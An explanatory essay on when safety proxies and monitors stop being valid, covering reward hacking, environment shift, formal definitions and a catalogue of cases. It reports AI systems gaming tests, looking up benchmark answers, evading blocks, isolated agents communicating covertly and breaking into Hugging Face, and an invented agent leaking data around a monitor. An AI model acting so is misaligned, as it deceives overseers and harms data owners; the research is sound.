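# Detecting when a safety proxy has stopped being valid, and what reward hacking cases can show about it

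## Safety proxies and the two ways they fail

A safety proxy is a measurable signal that people use in place of the safety property they care about, which is called the target. If a company wants an AI system to keep customer records private, the target is privacy, and the proxy might be "the system made no call to a tool that sends data outside". Similarly, a driver who cares about how much petrol is in the tank looks at the fuel gauge, which works well enough for years.

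A proxy is valid while its reading still separates safe from unsafe behaviour as well as it did when someone checked it. A monitor is a program or model that reads the proxy while a system runs and can raise an alarm or block an action. In the car, the monitor is the warning light. A detector is a method for telling when the proxy has stopped being valid, either because a system exploits it or because the signal's meaning has changed. Most cars have no detector for a stuck needle, so the driver finds out only after the car has stopped.

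*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models go wrong, uses nearly the same vocabulary and adds a warning. Proxy and target diverge when the proxy improves while the target, measured independently, stagnates or gets worse. A good proxy score cannot reveal this, so a second measurement is needed. If that measurement reuses the same test items or the same judge, the two can agree because they share an error. A noisy measurement of the target can also make a valid proxy look invalid.

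### Why people watch proxies

People use proxies partly because checking safety directly takes too much money or labor. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain that developers train language models against substitute scores because true human preferences are expensive to collect and hard to observe, and because properties such as truthfulness and safety are hard to define with a simple algorithm. Direct checking is also impractical when a system is at work, since someone would have to read a thousand actions a day and trace where the data in each one ended up.

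Safety proxies are also useful because they can give warning before harm occurs. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires developers to define safety performance indicators, and *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes the two kinds. Lagging indicators count events that have already happened, such as incidents. Leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, point to trouble before a severe loss. The standard does not accept lagging indicators alone, which is reasonable because they cannot warn of a harm before it happens. But a leading indicator can give early warning only because it measures something other than the harm, so it is always a proxy.

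*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) defines an indicator as a metric with a threshold over a stated exposure (a period of time or a number of events), such as "no outside calls in a day". UL 4600 also ties each indicator to a claim in the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The threshold can detect a change in the metric, but it can't detect that the claim has become false if the metric stays the same.

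*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure in AI safety benchmarks. Designers first turn an abstract idea of safety into prompts or scenarios, then reduce a model's answers to a number. Only 79 of the benchmarks reviewed (38%) explicitly base their definitions or proxies on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. For the others, it is hard to say what the number measures, even when the benchmark is first published.

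### Reward hacking and environment shift

A proxy that was sound when someone checked it can still fail later, because either the AI's behaviour or the world around the AI changes.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was for. What changes is the policy, the rule by which an AI system chooses its actions; the environment stays fixed. Wang and colleagues write $r^{\star}$ for the true objective, $\tilde{r}$ for the proxy reward and $r^{\star} - \tilde{r}$ for the gap between them. Reward hacking, on their account, occurs when optimisation shifts a model towards outputs that maximise $\tilde{r}$ while degrading $r^{\star}$. Early in training the two go together. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy into kinds of output that the evaluator's training data barely covered, and there the superficial marks of quality dominate the score. If a flawed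 checker gives a fabricated argument the same mark as a valid proof, and fabrication is cheaper, training will tend to find the fabrication. (Formal definitions differ on how bad things must get before this counts as hacking; the one by Skalse and colleagues requires the expected true reward to fall.)

Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The extremal mechanism fits the story above. Optimisation carries the system outside the range in which proxy and goal were correlated, which can happen without any change in the world.

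In environment shift, the policy stays fixed but the tools, data or systems around the AI change, so its actions have new effects even though they may look the same. In *SoK*, a systematic review of the reusable procedures known as agent skills, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that skills that were safe when written may become unsafe as the environment evolves. A change in a tool or data format can invalidate an assumption in a skill that nobody has edited. An attacker can cause this deliberately, for instance by editing a web page that the skill visits. It also happens by accident, when a developer ships an update without knowing that an agent relied on the old behaviour. In experiments reported in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026), some calls that a model had already composed had a different effect after a tool update.

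Such changes are hard to monitor because so many of them are harmless. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) gives the example of a version number, which is irrelevant in a comment, but which the skill depends on when it fixes which version of a package to install. An alarm on every change in the environment would go off constantly. The paper proposes checking only whether the assumptions a skill relies on still hold, which is sensible if someone has written those assumptions down.

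### An invented example: save_note

The following example is invented, and its numbers are round on purpose.

An AI agent, meaning a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, makes 1,000 calls a day to a tool named save_note. Each call writes a short text to a folder on a local disk, and 20 of the daily calls (2%) contain private data such as a customer's phone number. The company's target is that no private data leaves the company. Its proxy is the number of calls to tools that send data outside, which a monitor counts using a fixed list of tools (email, file upload and so on). The count is zero every day, which is correct because the private notes stay on the disk.

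Then an unannounced update to the note software starts publishing the notes folder on the web. The agent still makes the same 1,000 calls, with the same sort of text in them. Since save_note is not on the list of outside tools, the monitor still reads zero, but twenty private notes now leak every day. An engineer who tested the monitor against its specification would find nothing wrong.

The proxy in this story can also fail through reward hacking, without any update. In this version, the folder stays private, and the company keeps training the agent on a score that rewards finished tasks and subtracts points for every outside call the monitor counts. The agent learns to finish some tasks faster by pasting private notes into web searches, which the monitor doesn't count because they aren't on its list.

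| Per day | At the start | After the update | After the agent learns to use searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| save_note calls | 1,000 | 1,000 | 980 |
| Web searches with private notes in them | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Calls that the monitor counts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Private notes that leave the company | 0 | 20 | 20 |

### Which cases occur, and what a case means

Statisticians can separate the update from the searches with two distributions, P(X) and P(Y | X). X is everything an observer can record about a case, and Y is the answer that matters. P(X) describes how often each kind of case occurs, and P(Y | X) is the probability of each answer given that kind of case.

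If more self-employed people file tax returns this year, the mix of cases changes but the rules do not. If the legislature changes the tax law, the same person with the same income and deductions can go from compliant to non-compliant. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) uses tax law to illustrate this second kind of change, a change in P(Y | X), and adds a numerical example. Two products each make up half of output, and each is defective 10% of the time; then someone improves one of them and halves its defect rate. Counting products would not reveal the change, because each still makes up half of output. The paper uses the term "pure class drift" for cases where P(Y | X) changes and P(X) does not.

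Papers use these terms inconsistently. Webb and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of X and Y. *Frouros* (2022), which presents a software library for detecting drift, uses it only for a change in P(Y | X) and calls a change in P(X) "data drift". Stating which distribution changed is safer than relying on either term.

If X is a call with its arguments and Y is whether private data leaves the company, the save_note update is pure class drift. The mix of calls stays the same, but the probability that saving a private note leaks it goes from 0 to 1. With the searches, the mix of calls changes. Putting a private note in a web search would always have leaked it, but the agent made no such searches until training led it to.

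Whether the two failures can be told apart depends on what X includes. If X is only the monitor's reading, they look identical, because in both cases the share of calls that leak, given a reading of zero, rises from 0 to 2%. Someone who has the full record of calls can tell them apart, but only because the searches appear in that record and the update does not.

This matters because labels, the confirmed values of Y, tend to come late or never. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) recommends treating a change in P(X) as an early sign of trouble when labels are missing, and the label-free method in *Online Drift Detection with Maximum Concept Discrepancy* (2024) monitors only P(X). Either approach has a fair chance of detecting the problem with the searches, since 20 odd-looking queries a day appear where there were none. Neither would detect the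 problem with the agent's calls after the update, because P(X) does not change there.

### How to score a detector

Two numbers recur in the research on detectors. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the probability that the detector scores a random bad case above a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

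Suppose a detector scores three records of bad behaviour by an agent at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless records at 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are twelve ways to pair a bad record with a harmless one. The bad record at 0.9 scores higher than all four harmless records, and the other two bad records each score higher than three. The bad record therefore scores higher in ten of the twelve pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.83. To raise alarms, the detector also needs a threshold. At 0.5, it catches two of the three bad records and flags one of the four harmless ones, a false positive rate of 25%. At 0.85, it catches only one bad record and flags no harmless ones. The AUROC is the same at both thresholds because it depends only on how the detector ranks the records.

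Even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms when harmless cases are plentiful. Before the save_note update, all 1,000 daily calls are harmless, so a 1% rate means ten false alarms a day. A detector's AUROC also depends on which cases are being compared. A detector that reads only the calls scores 0.5 at telling calls made after the update from calls made before it, because the calls are alike. A detector that flags every note containing private data would score a perfect 1 at picking out leaks after the update, but the day before the update it would have flagged 20 notes that weren't being sent anywhere.

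*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested DonkeyRail, a public classifier that compares an AI email agent's reply with the records the agent had retrieved and treats close resemblance as a sign that the reply is passing on a planted instruction. Resemblance served as a proxy for whether the instruction made the next two agents in the chain act on it. In runs with one language model, 19 replies had that effect, and the classifier missed 8 of them at its default threshold. It also flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies (36%), mostly where the user had asked for a quotation or the reuse of a template. Xiao then raised the threshold until no reply in a calibration set triggered an alarm. On new request templates, the classifier still flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies, and it caught only one of the 19 replies that had passed on the instruction successfully.

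The tasks were artificial, and a second model never spread the instruction, so these rates are weak evidence about other systems. Xiao's more general mathematical result is that a detector can rank cases perfectly against a surface label, such as text similarity, and still have any AUROC from 0 to 1 against the behaviour that matters. An AUROC is only as informative as its labels, which are often proxies too.

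Researchers have collected and labelled many cases of reward hacking, and have built and scored detectors on them. They have much less labelled data for environment shift, and Jiang and colleagues found proactive drift detection "largely absent from current systems". It is unclear whether evidence about reward hacking can support a detector for environment shift. Wang and colleagues worry that filters tuned to past hacks will miss new ones, and a software update differs from past hacks even more than a new hack does, because the agent has not changed its behaviour at all.

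## When a proxy can be trusted, according to the formal definitions

Researchers have tried to define when a proxy is safe to rely on, and their definitions set very different standards. Most use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The program moves between states by taking actions, and a transition function $T$ gives the probability of each next state for each action in each state. The value of a policy, written $J$, is the total reward the program collects on average by following it, with later rewards counting for less. $R$ is the true reward and $\tilde{R}$ is the proxy.

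### Ranking every pair of policies correctly

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare policies two at a time. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_{\tilde R}(\pi) > J_{\tilde R}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_R(\pi) < J_R(\pi').$$

A proxy is hackable if switching from some policy $\pi'$ to another policy $\pi$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true reward. An unhackable proxy may still give two policies the same score when their true rewards differ.

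Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally but not the kitchen is unhackable, because any choice of rooms that scores higher on it is at least as good for the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it ranks the attic (worth 1) above the bedroom and the kitchen together (worth 2). Even a harmless-looking proxy that rewards every room equally can fail. It works if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if the kitchen is worth 3, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two rooms together, which the proxy ranks higher.

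This assumes that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but a stochastic policy can clean a room with some probability. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.4 and always cleans the kitchen. On the proxy that ignores the kitchen, the first policy scores 0.5 and the second 0.4, but their true values are 0.5 and 1.4. So the proxy that was unhackable for deterministic policies is hackable once stochastic policies are allowed.

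Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value.

The reason is geometric. For each state and action, count how often a policy takes that action there, again with later visits counting for less. The policy's value is the sum of reward times count, so a reward function works like an arrow in the space of counts: value rises as the counts move in the arrow's direction. Scale the true arrow and the proxy arrow to length one, and call them $u$ and $\tilde u$, with an angle $\theta$ between them. A small step in the direction $u-\tilde u$ changes the true value in proportion to $u\cdot(u-\tilde u)=1-\cos\theta$, which is positive, and the proxy value in proportion to $\tilde u\cdot(u-\tilde u)=\cos\theta-1$,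 which is negative. When every stochastic policy is available, there is always room for such a step, and the policies at its two ends form a reversed pair. The only escape is for the arrows to point the same way. (The arrows here leave out any component that no change of policy could affect.)

The problem remains even if we consider only policies with nearly the best possible score, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets still leave room to change a policy slightly in every direction.

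A finite list of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a finite environment, has gaps between its members, so a small angle between the proxy's arrow and the true reward's need not reverse any pair. Skalse and colleagues prove that a finite list always has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. One can be found by turning the true reward's arrow just until two policies it ranks differently become tied. No pair has reversed at that point, so the proxy is unhackable.

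*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to the theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one straight line, as they do when there are only two policies. If they do, any other reward ranks the policies in the same order, ranks them in the opposite order or ties them all. Even with the correction, the theorem establishes only that a safe proxy exists. Finding it would require knowing the true reward, and developers use proxies because they don't know the true reward.

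Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" because it counts harmless reversals, such as behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true value. For example, a robot in training to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change instead, but it's very unlikely to learn to do that. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the policy that results from a hackable proxy may do well or badly. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. This is sensible advice, but it relies heavily on the validation.

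### Tracking the target under ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, begin with how people choose proxies in practice. A designer imagines some typical behaviour and picks a measure that tracks the goal under that behaviour. Their definition therefore includes a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. $\tilde R$ is a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation $\rho$ with $R$ over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does:

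$$J_R(\pi) < J_R(\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

The correlation requirement rules out cases like optimising the exact opposite of the true reward, which few people would call hacking a proxy, though it also produces a terrible policy. Because the definition compares the result with the base policy, a mediocre result isn't hacking unless it is worse than what the designer already had.

Their traffic example comes from a simulation in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022). Cars join a highway from an on-ramp. A standard model of human driving controls most of them, and a trained policy controls the rest. The goal is short commutes, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. When cars drive as humans do, a higher average speed means shorter commutes. But a policy trained hard to raise average speed learns to stop its car on the on-ramp. No cars can merge,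 so the many cars already on the highway never slow down and the average speed rises, but the people behind the stopped car never get to work.

Pan and colleagues found that small neural networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to block the ramp. They also proposed a test for detecting policies like the ramp-blocking ones as anomalies. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, the base policy earned a true reward of −2.28 thousand and a policy trained on speed alone earned −57.38 thousand, where closer to zero is better.

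The two groups report opposite correlations between the proxy and the true reward in this merging task. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation over single states and actions under human-like driving, where higher speeds went along with shorter commutes. Pan and colleagues used very similar rewards and found a negative correlation over whole runs of policies that they had trained themselves. Both can be right, because the correlation depends on which behaviour is sampled. A developer's report that a proxy is "90% correlated with safety" is therefore incomplete unless it also describes the behaviour sampled.

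Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Let $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) measure how far the new policy's mix of states and actions has moved from the base policy's mix. Then

$$\frac{J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J_{\tilde R}(\pi)-J_{\tilde R}(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

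The left side is the improvement in true reward, which nobody can observe. The right side is the improvement in the proxy minus a penalty for distance. The penalty is there because a share $1-\rho^2$ of the proxy's variation is unrelated to the true reward, and a policy can raise its score through that share alone. The farther the policy moves, the more it can gain this way.

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.8, and the share of time spent in one kind of situation rises from 10% under the base policy to 50% under the new one. If nothing else about the mix changes, $\chi^2$ is $0.4^2/0.1+0.4^2/0.9$, or about 1.78, and the penalty is $0.6\times1.33=0.8$. If the proxy has risen by 1.2 standard deviations, the true reward has risen by at least $(1.2-0.8)/0.8=0.5$ standard deviations. If the proxy has risen by only 0.7, the bound is negative and does not guarantee any improvement.

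The guarantee holds only if the new policy never does anything that the base policy never does, and in some environments no policy can push the bound above zero. Still, the guarantee suggests training the policy to maximise the proxy minus a penalty of $\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

How well a penalty works depends heavily on what it compares. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The base policy earned −72.6 (again in thousands), and training on the proxy alone gave −599. Developers of language models commonly penalise differences in the choice of action, and the usual penalty of this kind gave −73.4, slightly worse than no training at all. Slightly smaller doses look almost the same individually, but together they lead to very different glucose levels. Penalising the change in the whole mix of states and actions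 gave −47.6. In the traffic simulation, the same penalty gave −1.15, about half the base policy's loss. The penalty results are for the best strength that Laidlaw and colleagues tried. Choosing that strength requires the true reward, so a developer without access to the true reward might do worse.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. In the cleaning robot example, suppose the base policy tosses a coin to decide whether to clean each room, which earns a true reward of 1.5 on average. The proxy that ignores the kitchen then has a correlation of about 0.82 with the true reward. The best policy on that proxy cleans the attic and the bedroom, which earns a true reward of at least 2, so there is no reward hacking under this definition, even though the proxy and the true reward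 rank some pair of stochastic policies in opposite orders.

Later work builds on the looser definition. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), for example, trains a policy against every proxy sufficiently correlated with the true reward, so that the policy depends less on any single proxy's flaws.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

In the traffic simulation, optimisation broke the link between speed and commute time by taking the cars into situations that human drivers hardly ever create. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, set out the four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law:

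- Regressional: the measure is the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest scores also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone.
- Extremal: as described earlier, optimisation leaves the range where the old relationship held. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds beyond its design limit, so its readings there no longer predict damage in the same way.
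- Causal: the person who relies on the measure intervenes and changes how things depend on one another. Someone who builds many windmills where a model predicts strong wind will alter the wind.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals causes the failure. In a story about colonial India, which may not be true, the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

Causal failures always involve a change in the world. Adversarial failures sometimes do, as with the cobra breeders, but an agent can also do harm just by selecting among existing cases. Regressional and extremal failures need no change in the world. Manheim and Garrabrant call one form of extremal failure a "change in regime", but they mean that selection moves the system into a region where different rules already applied.

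Even the causal and adversarial kinds of Goodhart effect don't cover the save_note update, in which new software began to publish a folder of private notes. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse that optimisation causes, and the software's developers weren't optimising the company's proxy, which they had probably never heard of. If an attacker had published the folder to get data past the monitor, the case would count as adversarial, although the notes would leak in the same way.

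### Making the environment a variable

Skalse and colleagues define hackability relative to a set of policies and an environment, written $(S, A, T, I, \_, \gamma)$. These are the states, the actions, the transition function, the starting probabilities, a blank for the reward and the rate at which later rewards lose weight. The true reward and the proxy take turns in the blank, and $T$ is the same for both. $T$ also enters the reward itself. If the true reward depends on the next state $s'$, Skalse and colleagues replace it with its average over what might happen next:

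$$R(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,R(s,a,s').$$

So a change in $T$ can change $R(s,a)$ even when people value every outcome as they did before. In the save_note example, the company objects to leaks as much after the update as before, but the call that saves a private note has become harmful because the next state now includes a copy of the note on the web.

Laidlaw and colleagues also keep the environment fixed, so their $\rho$ and $\chi^2$ both describe what policies encounter under a single set of transition probabilities. Suppose an update affects the base policy as well. An agent that behaves exactly like the base policy can't do worse than it, so the definition never counts that agent as reward hacking, however many notes leak. This classification is fair because the agent hasn't exploited anything, but the definition would be no use as an alarm.

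*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* keeps the reward fixed and varies the environment. Two transition functions $T$ and $T'$ are exploitable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi')>J_{T'}(\pi).$$

The paper is about programs that plan inside an inaccurate simulation of the world, but the definition fits a software update just as well if $T$ is the environment before the update and $T'$ is the environment after it. For example, saving private notes with save_note may be better than not saving them under $T$ but worse under $T'$.

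The impossibility result carries over to transition functions. When all stochastic policies are available, two transition functions always produce such a reversal, unless they rank the policies in the same order or one of them makes all policies equally good. For finite lists of policies, a counterexample in the paper shows that conditions like those Skalse and colleagues rely on do not give a general guarantee, and the paper leaves open what conditions would be enough. The mathematics is harder because value is not linear in $T$.

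The paper also proves that one can construct a case of reward hacking from any case of exploitation, in the original environment, by choosing a suitable second reward. The construction starts from the two policies that swap places, and nobody can identify them without knowing what the new environment does. The result therefore doesn't make environment shift a special case of reward hacking that a hacking detector would cover.

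The result is more hopeful when the environment changes only slightly. Let $\delta$ be the largest change in the outcome probabilities of any action in any state, from 0 for no change to 1 for entirely different outcomes. Let $h=1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly the number of future steps that matter, and let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. If $h<\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, no policy can beat another by more than $\varepsilon$ in one environment and lose to it by more than $\varepsilon$ in the other. This limits reversals to about $100\delta$ when $h=10$ and about $10{,}000\delta$ when $h=100$.

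The result is of little use for an update like the one to save_note. If a single call gets a completely new effect, $\delta$ is 1, even if the agent rarely makes that call. The paper's sharper bound then allows reversals of up to $h-1$, or 9 out of a possible 10 for ten steps.

### Four actions and one update

This example of environment shift uses invented numbers. An agent takes four actions equally often, and an update changes what the fourth one does.

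| Action | Proxy score | True value before the update | True value after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | −10 |

Before the update, the correlation between proxy and true value is 1. Afterwards the average true value is −1, and the four true values differ from it by 2, 3, 4 and −9. The proxy scores differ from their own average of 2.5 by −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Multiplying these pairwise and adding up gives −16. The squared differences add up to 110 for the true values and 5 for the proxy scores, so the correlation is

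$$\frac{-16}{\sqrt{5\times110}}\approx-0.68.$$

The agent still takes each action a quarter of the time, and its average proxy score is still 2.5. Since neither its actions nor their scores have changed, no statistic computed from them alone can detect the update.

Before the update, this proxy passes every test in the definitions. It ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, which is the only non-trivial way to be unhackable over all stochastic policies. With $\rho$ equal to 1, the penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues is zero, so a developer may optimise the proxy without restraint and will get an agent that always takes action D. That agent earns 4 per action before the update and −10 after it.

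Measuring the correlation again after the update helps, but checking only that it is still positive isn't enough. Suppose the agent takes action D 1% of the time and each of the others 33% of the time. After the update, the average true value has fallen only from 2.02 to 1.88, and the correlation is about 0.35, so a developer who checked only its sign would keep the proxy. But putting the new correlation into the bound shows that a switch to action D alone raises the proxy by 2.4 standard deviations and incurs a penalty of 9.3, so the guarantee no longer covers that switch.

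A validity check done before an update therefore shows only that the proxy tracked the target for the behaviour in the sample, with the effects that actions had at the time. This remains true after the software changes, but relying on the proxy then requires separate evidence that the actions still have the same effects. Old records can't provide this evidence, because the true values in them date from before the update, and a correlation computed from them would still be 1. In the example, someone would have to take action D again and observe its effects.

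## The catalogue of known reward hacking cases and what it can prove

In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, published a spreadsheet of cases in which an AI system met the literal terms of its objective without doing what its designer wanted. She merged lists that several people already kept. The spreadsheet started with 30 examples, and readers had contributed another 20 by the time she looked back on the project.

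Anyone can submit a case through a public form, and Krakovna decides whether to include it. The behaviour has to be clearly a hack, so she rejects results that are only surprising or mediocre. She also wants the list to persuade people, who tend to respond to a single loophole by saying that the designer should close it. That response is much less convincing after fifty loopholes. The list is good for persuading people, but a detector has to work on cases that nobody has listed yet.

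### Ten cases

Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed around 1980, is among the oldest cases. It invented rules of thumb and rated each one by how much it had contributed to useful discoveries. One rule reached a very high rating only by adding its own name to the credits for other rules' discoveries.

In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) retells three early cases from DeepMind's collection. A boat in a racing game circled to collect bonus items and never finished the race. A robot claw hovered in front of a ball, which made a human observer think the claw had grasped it. A simulated body used a bug in the physics software to slide along the ground instead of learning to walk. In each case the system came across a high-scoring behaviour more or less by accident, and training reinforced it.

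Reward hacking can happen without a game or even a reward in the usual sense. John Zech and colleagues (2018), whom Rogero cites, studied models trained on labelled chest X-rays to recognise pneumonia. The models had partly learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. The models did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals.

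In April 2026, OpenAI explained why several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins and gremlins. The company had built a reward model to give its AI a "Nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. OpenAI then used such answers to train new models, which made the habit stronger.

Recent cases look more deliberate. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent AI evaluation organisation METR, describes tests of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it acts, on programming and research tasks. METR also varied the prompt. In the figures that Rogero reproduces, the hacking rate was 80% both with the original prompt and with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% with a request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. If METR ran each version 20 times, which would fit these round figures,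 the gap between 80% and 95% is three runs, so the request may have made no difference.

In March 2026 Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and then looked for the test's answers online. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones. In June the software company Cursor had another model review 731 records of Claude Opus 4.8 fixing bugs. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful fixes came from finding a known solution, though it may have misjudged some of them.

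The most serious case is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. Hugging Face hosts AI models and test sets, and OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during an evaluation of their hacking skills. Before that, according to Rogero, OpenAI's models had exploited an internal software management system for over two months, at first to pass messages to each other and later with administrator control. OpenAI did not know about this until the system crashed in early July. OpenAI then removed the models' access, fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the agents had found a new way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they reached the internet.

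Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk investigated the incident for METR and reported in August 2026. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have acted mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. OpenAI's technical report on the incident (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

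The table sorts these ten cases by whether the policy changed, whether the environment changed, and how people noticed. A policy counts as changed if the system behaved differently from what people had in mind when they chose the measure. Neither Krakovna nor Rogero sorts cases this way, and a few of the classifications are debatable.

| Case | Policy changed? | Environment changed? | How people noticed |
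|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Yes, it wrote new rules | No | A rule had an oddly high rating |
| Boat race | Yes, in training | No | By watching |
| Robot claw | Yes, in training | No | By watching, although it fooled an observer at first |
| Simulated body | Yes, in training | No | By watching |
| Pneumonia scans | Not after training | Yes, the scans came from other hospitals | Accuracy fell on scans with known diagnoses |
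| Goblins | Yes, over several rounds of training | Partly, since old answers became training data | Odd words in ordinary answers |
| o3 in METR's tests | Yes, a new model took existing tests | No | High scores, then close reading |
| Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp | Yes, a new model | No | Anthropic analysed the runs |
| Opus 4.8 on code fixes | Yes, a new model | No | Another model read the records |
| Hugging Face | Yes | Yes, the agents changed it | A crash, then the victim's disclosure |

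In seven of the ten cases, the environment did not change. In two more, the AI systems' own actions changed it. The pneumonia models are the only case in which the system stayed the same while its environment changed for outside reasons. Even they differ from the save_note agent, whose calls looked the same before and after the update. Scans from another hospital often look different, so someone who compared the new images with the old ones might have become suspicious. The researchers could also check the models against diagnoses, while the company in the save_note example had no equivalent check.

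People sometimes change the environment to stop a hack. When the Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, a code-sharing site, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands. The agents' policy changed after the environment did, and that policy change leaves traces that a monitor can look for.

Most of the ten measures stood for performance, such as points in a game or a correct answer. Safety proxies have been hacked too, though fewer of the well-known cases involve them. Anthropic, for instance, rolled back a training run in which agents had learned to earn an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers. Rogero reports that the research organisation Transluce looked at real coding sessions and found high rates of both false claims of success and behaviour that weakened monitoring or review. It classed nearly 2% of the sessions as severe.

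### Rates from planted opportunities

A list of hacks can't show how often systems hack, because it leaves out the times when a system could have hacked and didn't. To measure that rate, evaluators use tasks with a known opportunity to hack. These include honeypots, where evaluators plant a shortcut and automatically record whether a system takes it.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests models in eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In one, a model has to complete several written tasks, but the file for one task is empty. The model knows that the checker looks only for an answer in the right format, and it hacks if it makes up an answer without mentioning the empty file. In another, a customer service agent is supposed to give every customer a link for rating its performance. Hacking is measured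 by how much more often the agent withholds the link from a hostile customer than from a friendly one. Every leading model tested hacked at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 hacked most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often.

They also compared four pairs of models. In each pair, the second model was the first after further training that included reinforcement learning for reasoning. The hacking rate rose in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms (a 32% rise would take a rate of 10% to 13.2%). The 32% rise was in a pair whose first model had already trained on other models' written reasoning. In the other three pairs, the rate rose by at least 56%. Averaged by setting, the increase was 301% for coding tasks and 43% for the rest.

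Reinforcement learning may well have taught the models to hack, since the training included a lot of coding and the increase in hacking was largest there. But some of the increase is probably a gain in skill, because the earlier models often got stuck in the more complicated settings, and a model that can't make progress on a task can't hack it either. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also had no access to the leading models' training records, so they couldn't tell how much of those models' hacking came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much came from a general style of reasoning.

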